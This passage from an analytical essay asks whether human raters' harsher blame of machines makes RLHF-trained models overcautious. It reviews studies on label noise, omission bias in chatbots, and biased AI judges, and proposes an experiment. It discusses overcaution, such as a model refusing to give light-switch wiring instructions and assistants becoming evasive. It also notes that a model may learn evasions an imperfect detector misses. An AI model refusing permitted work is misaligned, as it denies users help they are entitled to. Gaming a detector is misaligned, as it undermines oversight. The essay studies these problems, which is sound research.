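Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's early assistant project, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results.

Wu measured the reward signal as the average score difference between the chosen and rejected answers in a separate set of comparisons. For the small model, this signal fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, this took about 33 percent. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, hardly changed, because the chosen answer can still score higher when the difference shrinks. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

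The loss of signal still mattered for choosing answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The more wrong labels a reward model had learned from, the less its picks improved on a random choice, and with half the labels swapped there was no improvement. Yet the scores that the model trained on half-swapped labels gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

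Blame would probably do a different kind of damage, because it would push choices in one direction. Suppose again that 73 of 100 raters prefer the light-switch instructions, and compare two ways of getting 30 labels wrong:

| Labels | Raters recorded as choosing the instructions | Instructions' lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 73 | 1.0 |
| 30 swapped at random | about 59 | 0.36 |
| 30 changed from the instructions to caution | 43 | −0.28 |

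If 30 labels are swapped at random, about 22 move toward caution and 8 toward the instructions, so the swaps partly cancel out. Random swaps shrink the instructions' lead, but on average they can't reverse it unless more than half of the labels are wrong. Changing 30 labels toward caution puts the cautious answer ahead, and more data with the same bias wouldn't fix that.

If a pair is close, a one-way bias can reverse the ranking by changing even fewer labels. The stricter standard for machines did so by changing only 12 labels in 100. That is less than the 16 percent that halved the signal in Wu's small reward model, but Wu's figure covers a whole dataset and the 12 labels concern a single pair.

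Wu also found that errors on close pairs harmed the reward models more than errors on clear pairs. Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences almost destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest differences left most of it intact. In the small model, errors on close pairs reversed the ranking of 40 percent of the test pairs, while errors on clear pairs reversed 23 percent.

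Blame would mostly affect close pairs too, because slight unease won't change the choice of a rater who strongly prefers one answer. But Wu swapped every pair in the close group, while blame would change only some of them, and only where the answers differ in something people blame machines for. I would therefore expect less damage to the reward model overall, mostly in how it handles risk.

An accuracy test would be even less likely to reveal the raters' bias than in Wu's experiment. If the test labels come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will predict those labels better.

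### How firmly do raters hold their choices?

If raters barely know why they chose an answer, a small cue such as machine authorship could change their choice. Wu tested whether raters know their reasons with a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and then asks them to explain it. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. In four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

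Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some defended in detail the answer they had rejected. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

This is weaker evidence of arbitrary choices than it seems. The swap came after the choice, so the original label would have been correct. Participants also saw only one answer on the second page and had to remember the other. They may have had a good reason for their choice and forgotten which text it applied to. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave explanations that matched the answer they had chosen.

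Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't necessarily make the choices more stable. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4 and 33 percent of the time. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time. Normally nobody argues with an AI judge, so this matters mainly if the prompt hints at which answer the developer wants.

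### When the reward model departs from its raters

A trained model can also have a bias that its raters didn't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of training data, these features correlated weakly and negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36 on average). For length alone, the figures were −0.09 and +0.67.

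The researchers conclude that standard RLHF magnifies subtle patterns in the data. But magnification alone would have turned a weak dislike of long answers into a strong one, and instead the reward model came to prefer them. It must have learned that preference less directly. A reward model that favors cautious answers therefore doesn't prove that its raters favored them.

### A driving experiment

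One experiment did train a policy on people's moral preferences about a machine's actions. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car can't brake in time and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of possible outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it, with some basic safety rewards, to train the car's decision system.

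In 42.5 percent of the test scenarios, the system chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. When the researchers trained it on a reward computed from the scenario instead of on human preferences, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent.

Mbrice and colleagues argue that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm, and that the system faithfully learned this preference, which they describe as omission bias. If they are right, RLHF transferred a bias in human judgment to a machine's decisions.

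However, the system never swerved left, which was the correct action in half of the scenarios. That alone limited its accuracy to about 50 percent. Omission bias would explain a general reluctance to swerve, but the system still swerved right, and a dislike of action would not favor one side over the other. A failure in training is at least as plausible. The researchers report that the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its small dataset, and that they updated it less often to limit this problem.

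Even if the raters' preferences caused the result, it wouldn't show an effect of blame toward machines. There were only two raters, and neither judged the same choices by a human driver, so they might have wanted a human to stay on course too.

### Evasive answers

In a well-known case, Anthropic's early assistant became too cautious because it learned from crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies. In its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of an AI model following written principles, and trained an assistant that explained its objections instead of dodging the question. It also told the crowdworkers who evaluated the assistant to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were harmless.

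The crowdworkers may have caused the original problem simply by following instructions to reward harmlessness, and not because they blamed machines. The fix shows that a developer can change how much evasiveness gets rewarded without changing anyone's view of machines.

Hosking and colleagues' result on refusals showed that raters don't always reward evasiveness. The prompts a developer collects feedback on therefore partly determine whether that feedback makes the model more or less cautious.

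### Omission bias in language models

More recent research has tested chatbots' moral advice for omission bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes four studies by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In one, they gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. A follow-up found that most models, unlike people, also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

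To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version with only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, showed neither. Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither, so the biases seem to come from what the chatbot version learned rather than from extra training itself.

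An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), concludes that the biases likely arise from training models as chatbots. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". That leaves open whether the company or the users were responsible. Chatbot training combines human preferences with example answers and the company's own rules, and comparing Llama versions can't show which of these caused the biases.

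*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. It separated the effects of pretraining, later training data and random variation between training runs, and found that pretraining was the main cause. Both findings could be true if pretraining gives a model a tendency that shows up only once it has learned to answer as a chatbot. Human feedback might then bring out a bias that began in pretraining.

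The size of the bias varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. One version asks whether the driver should tell the friend to do it. The other asks whether the driver should stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it seems to favor inaction itself rather than a particular outcome.

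The models did this in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 18 percent. The researchers had selected dilemmas likely to produce the bias. The eight models in the main test averaged about 30 percent on those dilemmas and 17 percent on a random selection. Most of the models are at least a year old, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

Inaction always meant answering "no" in this test, so the test can't distinguish omission bias from the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and her colleagues found. The results for GPT-4o also differ. It was among the models that Cheung and her colleagues found to be biased toward inaction, but it had the lowest rate of all 13 models in Lee and colleagues' test.

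In each of three model families, the larger model showed less of the bias than the smaller one. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 49 to 11 percent. Asking the eight main models to reason step by step also cut their average rate from 30 to 14 percent, although the share of dilemmas in which they chose to act both times rose from 6 to 14 percent. A tendency that changes this much with model size and prompting can't be a simple copy of raters' preferences. But Lee and colleagues didn't study how training affected it, and models of different sizes may have had different training.

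A model's omission bias is also poor evidence of blame directed at machines in particular. In most of the mine experiments, people showed less omission bias when judging a robot than when judging a human. A model that learned from those judgments of robots should favor inaction less than people do, but Cheung and her colleagues found that models favor it more. In the studies of missile strikes and forced medication, however, people were relatively favorable toward machines that refused to act, which could teach a model to favor inaction. Unless we know which pattern raters follow, we can't tell whether a model's preference for inaction came from a special standard for machines.

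### Models that blame machines

Some language models reproduce a blame asymmetry when asked to assign blame. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a new story in which a vehicle swerves to avoid another car, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They asked 259 people in China and two OpenAI models to rate, from 1 to 10, how much blame the driver deserved.

| Who judged | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the automated driver |
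|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

GPT-4's gap in blame between the automated and human drivers was almost twice as large as people's, because it blamed the automated driver as much as people did but the human driver much less. Part of the gap may come from the question. It asked about the automated system and its manufacturer together, and a company is easier to blame than a machine.

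The pattern was also less consistent on other measures. In four stories about accidents caused by bad luck, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's actions as more harmful than a human's but less intentional. In two of them, it also rated the car as less responsible.

Chu and colleagues collected these answers in 2023 and didn't establish where the asymmetry came from. They note that GPT-4 can't have memorized people's answers to a story that didn't exist when it was trained. It could still have learned a general suspicion of driverless cars from pretraining text, human feedback or both. The models were also judging someone else's conduct, and blaming a driverless car doesn't mean a chatbot will be more cautious in its own answers. The asymmetry could matter more if a developer used such a model as an AI rater, because its judgments would help train another model.

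### What else could make a model cautious?

A company may want a chatbot to send people to an electrician because it worries about lawsuits or bad publicity. It can write that preference into the instructions for raters, the example answers or the principles for an AI judge. Anthropic's early guidelines on expert advice, for example, could have produced cautious labels from unbiased raters. According to 404 Media, Cheung and her colleagues warn that the intuitions of the researchers who develop these models can be as poor a moral guide as those of laypeople.

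A trained model might refuse to explain how to replace a light switch because raters blame machines more than people, because raters dislike risky advice from anyone, because of a company rule, or because of an error in the reward model. The refusal looks the same in each case. To separate the first two causes, researchers would need to have raters compare the same answers under a human's name and under a machine's, then train a reward model on each set of comparisons. No published study appears to have done this, so the size of any effect of blame on a trained model is unknown.

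## What could measure or reduce the bias?

The most direct way to measure the bias is an experiment that varies the stated author. Developers can reduce some biases by dropping erratic raters, correcting the reward or using AI judges. But most of these methods can't single out a bias against machines, and some could make it worse.

### Hiding or randomizing the author

The simplest idea is to hide each answer's author from raters. This does little when raters have signed up to train a chatbot, because they will assume that a chatbot wrote everything. A developer would have to give them some reason to think that a person might have written some of the answers.

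Even without labels, raters will guess who wrote an answer, and their guesses aren't neutral. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, found that people tend to credit unlabeled works they like to humans, whatever the real source. So a developer can't measure the bias by asking raters who they think wrote each answer and then comparing the ratings, since a rater may have guessed "machine" because the answer was bad.

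Randomly telling raters that either a human or a machine wrote the answers solves this problem if the raters believe it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which studied how people judge flawed arguments, some participants rejected the stated source because the writing style didn't match what they expected from it. Raters who have read thousands of chatbot answers may be even harder to convince.

Mixing labels within an experiment can also affect how people judge AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and others with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Raters normally see only machine answers, so an experiment that labels one answer "human" and the next "AI"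 could create a penalty that doesn't exist in their ordinary work. It is safer to give each rater the same label for every answer.

The main drawback of falsely labeling a machine's replies as human is that it deceives the raters. A company could mislead a few hundred people in a study and explain afterward, but it could hardly mislead its whole workforce for years. Hiding the source would also remove differences that a developer wants to keep. For example, a rater who thinks a person wrote the reply has no reason to object when it mentions the writer's own pets. And if people are right to want a separate standard for machines, hiding the source discards a sound preference. False labels therefore make more sense for measuring the bias than for collecting all the training data.

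### Changing the question

A developer could also ask raters what the assistant should have done, rather than which answer is worse. The word "worse" may lead raters to imagine an accident and who would be at fault, while a question with "should" is about norms. In the mine studies, the blame people assigned differed between robots and humans more reliably than their views of what each should do. The new wording might therefore remove part of the asymmetry, but it would not remove any real difference in norms. Nobody seems to have tried it on raters.

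Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad words such as "helpful" with concrete criteria that raters judge one at a time. For the light-switch instructions, a developer could ask raters whether the steps are correct and whether they include checking that the wires are dead. Such questions leave less room for a rater's general feeling about machines to affect the rating. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and that decision could bring the bias back.

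Both changes are cheap to test. The developer gives half the raters each wording and compares their choices on the same pairs.

### Finding unreliable raters

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks on whether a rater has a stable preference:

- **Over time.** The rater judges the same item again later.
- **Framing.** The rater judges the same request in different words.
- **Order.** The rater sees the same two answers in the opposite order.
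- **Across items.** The rater judges several items that involve the same value, to see whether they take a consistent position.

Some raters were very inconsistent. One scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

The researchers measured how consistently each person rated harmful prompts. They divided the spread of the person's ratings within a topic, such as privacy, by the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person treats the topic consistently. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half.

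Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. It isn't clear how the 18.6 percent relates to these counts, and some verdicts on close prompts would change with any new draw of raters. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

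Filtering out erratic raters could worsen the bias against machines. A rater who always holds machines to a stricter standard passes all four checks, and would have more influence once the erratic raters were dropped. The researchers acknowledge that consistency checks miss people who interpret a criterion differently but apply their interpretation consistently. They suggest finding such people through interviews with 10 to 20 raters, or through statistical tests of whether particular items work differently for different groups.

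The simplest check, repeating some of the ratings, adds 5 to 10 percent to the cost of collecting them. In the researchers' example, 500 repeated ratings at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Including reworded items raises the added cost to 15 to 25 percent, and a full program with interviews and retests after a week or two adds more than 50 percent.

A developer could adapt the framing check to test for asymmetric blame by showing a rater the same pair twice, some days apart, attributed to a different source each time. But people sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to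 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case was hard. If 15 percent of choices changed on plain repetition and 20 percent changed when the source changed too, only the extra 5 percentage points could be due to the source. The direction of the changes is also informative, since blame should push more choices toward caution than away from it.

### Auditing for raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters who work under prolonged stress, for example because they keep reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no direct evidence that this happened in any company's data, but part of their analysis applies to any bias that raters share.

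If a fraction f of choices come from affected raters, and the strain raises their probability of choosing a certain answer by δ, the overall share of choices for that answer rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the share rises by 3 percentage points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. For blame toward machines, f could be close to 1, because nearly every rater knows that a machine wrote the answers. Even a small change in each rater's judgment would then shift the data by almost the same amount.

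Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit examines the finished model instead of the raters. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model, and measures how soon an answer offers comfort, how much comfort it offers before suggesting practical help, and how often the model refuses to engage. If strained raters shaped the model, it should be unusually comforting on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones. They plan a first trial on three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They stress that the audit can't show that strain caused any pattern it finds.

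An audit for blame would have the same weakness. It could compare a model's answers to risky and harmless questions, which would show the model's caution but not the reason for it.

The rater records that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want are more promising. These records include who made each choice, when, and under which instructions. Suppose a company's instructions referred to "text outputs" until a certain date and to "our AI's answers" afterward. If the same raters then began to choose cautious answers more often on similar questions, that would be evidence of a source effect, as long as nothing else had changed.

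### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues leave the raters' choices alone and change the score. They require that training not make a chosen trait more common than it was in the starting model. Of all the models that meet this condition, they select the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that exactly one such model exists, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer with the trait. For caution, the amount is

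deduction = (1/k) × ln(C / I), or zero if the result is negative.

Here k is the optimization pressure, and C and I are the averages of e^(k × score) for the cautious answers and the instructions. When caution led by 0.25 points and the pressure was 4, C / I was 2.72, so the deduction is 1/4, or 0.25 points. This cancels the lead, so the share of cautious answers stays at 30 percent instead of rising to 54.

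But unbiased raters would have lowered the share. With the standard that raters applied to humans, training cut it from 30 percent to 14 percent. To get that result, the developer would have to deduct 0.5 points, the whole difference between the two standards. The formula's correction prevents an increase in caution but does not undo the bias. If the bias only slows a decline in caution, the formula gives a correction of zero and the bias stays.

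One requirement for applying the method to blame is that the developer can recognize a cautious answer. An AI judge or a small trained classifier could do this, but Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. The model might learn to be evasive in ways the detector misses.

The developer must also know where caution is unwanted. Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement only when the user believes something false, which can be checked against the facts. There is no similar test for when a user should call an electrician, and penalizing caution everywhere would also discourage good warnings about gas leaks.

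To correct the bias, the developer must also know how much of raters' preference for cautious answers comes from blame. Ordinary preference data can't show this, so the correction requires an experiment that varies the source of the answers. The correction is also untested in full training. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work that made a model less sycophantic by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but that method involved selecting the best of several answers, not retraining the model.

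### Using AI judges

A developer using an AI judge can leave out the source without a cover story. Several studies have examined what happens when the source is included.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a certain country, or an AI model.

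Attributing a statement to an AI barely changed how much the models agreed with it. Compared with giving no source, it lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. Attributing the statement to "a person" also shifted each model's ratings slightly, in the same direction as the AI attribution did.

Nationality mattered much more. Deepseek's agreement fell by 6 points when the stated author was from China, and by 24 points on international relations. It rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the stated author was "a person" and at 0 percent when it was "a person from China". Its explanations suggest that the rating fell because the statement didn't fit the official view, which the model associated with Chinese authors. An AI judge could similarly mark down a chatbot's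 wiring instructions because it doesn't associate such instructions with assistants. Germani and Spitale did not test this, and their models rated agreement with opinions, not the quality of advice.

More recent models also show a small penalty for text labeled as AI-written. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in 90 AI-written texts and changed only the filename. Texts with names such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower out of 10 than the same texts with names that credited a human. These effects are far weaker than the one Haverals and Martin found among older models judging literary style.

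More importantly, Popov found that the effect of a label varied from one text to another. In an earlier test on four human-written documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and scored another 0.56 points lower. A penalty that varies like this may not cancel out when two answers are compared, even if both have the same label. Popov's texts were on harmless subjects, so they can't show whether the penalty varies with risk.

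The wording of a label can matter even when it names nobody. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas. They gave a set about 0.4 points more out of 7 when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of who had chosen it.

Popov suggests removing identifying information from the text before the judge sees it. An idw press release about Germani and Spitale's study recommends running the same evaluation with and without a source, and giving the judge fixed criteria. These tests are cheap, as Popov collected 25,920 scores for about $48.

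However, removing the label doesn't undo the judge's training. If human feedback trained it to rate cautious answers from assistants higher, it will still do so when it isn't told who wrote them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so any bias in GPT-4o's judgments could have passed to Tulu 3, which GPT-4o's original raters never saw.

### Written principles and automatic checks

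Written principles shift the decision from the rater to the people who write the principles. Those writers can address a double standard directly, for instance by instructing the judge to treat safety advice from a chatbot like the same advice in a printed repair manual. People outside the company can then read the rule and dispute it. But a company can write extra caution into its principles, as Anthropic did in its early guidelines for crowdworkers.

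Automatic checks can score answers without a human judge, which avoids the judge's bias in assigning blame. For example, a program can run code against tests or verify a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favors bad answers, the developer has specified the check badly.

Developers usually use these checks in addition to preference training. Tulu 3 learned from example answers, then from preferences, then from checkable tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models, released in 2025, also went through RLHF before training on checkable problems. A habit that a model picks up from preferences could survive the later stage, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to look for this in Tulu 3.

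Automated checks also work worst where blame is most likely to matter. A program can confirm that wiring instructions mention turning off the power, but it can't determine whether a stranger should get the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that human preferences remain central to safety training.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would follow the same answers from the rater to the trained model. It would have four stages.

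1. **Prepare the answers.** Researchers collect several thousand pairs of answers about wiring, medicine, money and similar subjects. In most pairs, one answer is more useful and the other more cautious. In the rest, the two are equally risky. The researchers remove phrases that reveal the author, such as "as an AI".
2. **Divide the raters at random.** One group learns that the staff of an advice service wrote all the answers, and the other that an AI did. Both groups see the same figure for how accurate the answers are, and both learn that their choices will train an AI. Without that last step, the experiment would confuse the effect of the author with the effect of training a machine, which made people stricter in the bargaining games.
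3. **Train the reward models.** The researchers train several reward models on each group's choices, all from the same starting point. They then shuffle the raters into two mixed groups and repeat the training, to see how large a difference arises by chance.
4. **Train the language models.** They train copies of one language model against each reward, at several levels of optimization pressure. Graders who don't know which copy wrote which answer then count the cautious answers to new questions.

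The researchers should ask raters at the end whether they believed the stated source, but keep those who doubted it in the main analysis. Raters may doubt the source because of the answers they saw, so removing them could make the two groups differ.

The experiment has to be large enough to detect small shifts in raters' choices, because training can amplify them. If the share of raters choosing the cautious answer rises from 50 to 53 percent, that answer's score rises by about 0.12 points relative to the other's. At a pressure of 4, this would raise the model's share of cautious answers from 30 to 41 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point shift, each group needs about 4,400 independent choices, or more if each rater makes several, because one person's choices resemble each other. With 50 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each group needs about 15,000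 choices, or 300 raters. At 50 cents a choice, the two groups would cost about $15,000, not including the equally risky pairs or the computing.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The "AI" group chooses caution more often, and its model becomes more cautious | Supports the claim that a stricter standard for machines makes models too cautious |
| The "AI" group chooses caution less often, and its model becomes less cautious | The source affects training, but through leniency |
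| The groups' choices differ by clearly less than 3 points | Counts against the claim, because raters' choices barely depend on the source |
| The choices differ, but the trained models don't | Counts against the claim, because the difference is lost in training |

A result would count against the claim only if its margin of error ruled out a shift large enough to matter. A lack of statistical significance wouldn't be enough.

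A positive result would show that the stated author changes what a model learns, but not that blame is the reason. To test that, the researchers could ask other people how much blame the author would deserve if each answer led to an injury, again telling half of them that the author is a human and the rest that it is an AI. If blame is the reason, raters' choices should shift most on the pairs where people blame the AI most heavily for the riskier answer, relative to a human. To measure how much doubts about competence add, a third group of raters could judge the AI's answers without seeing the accuracy figure.
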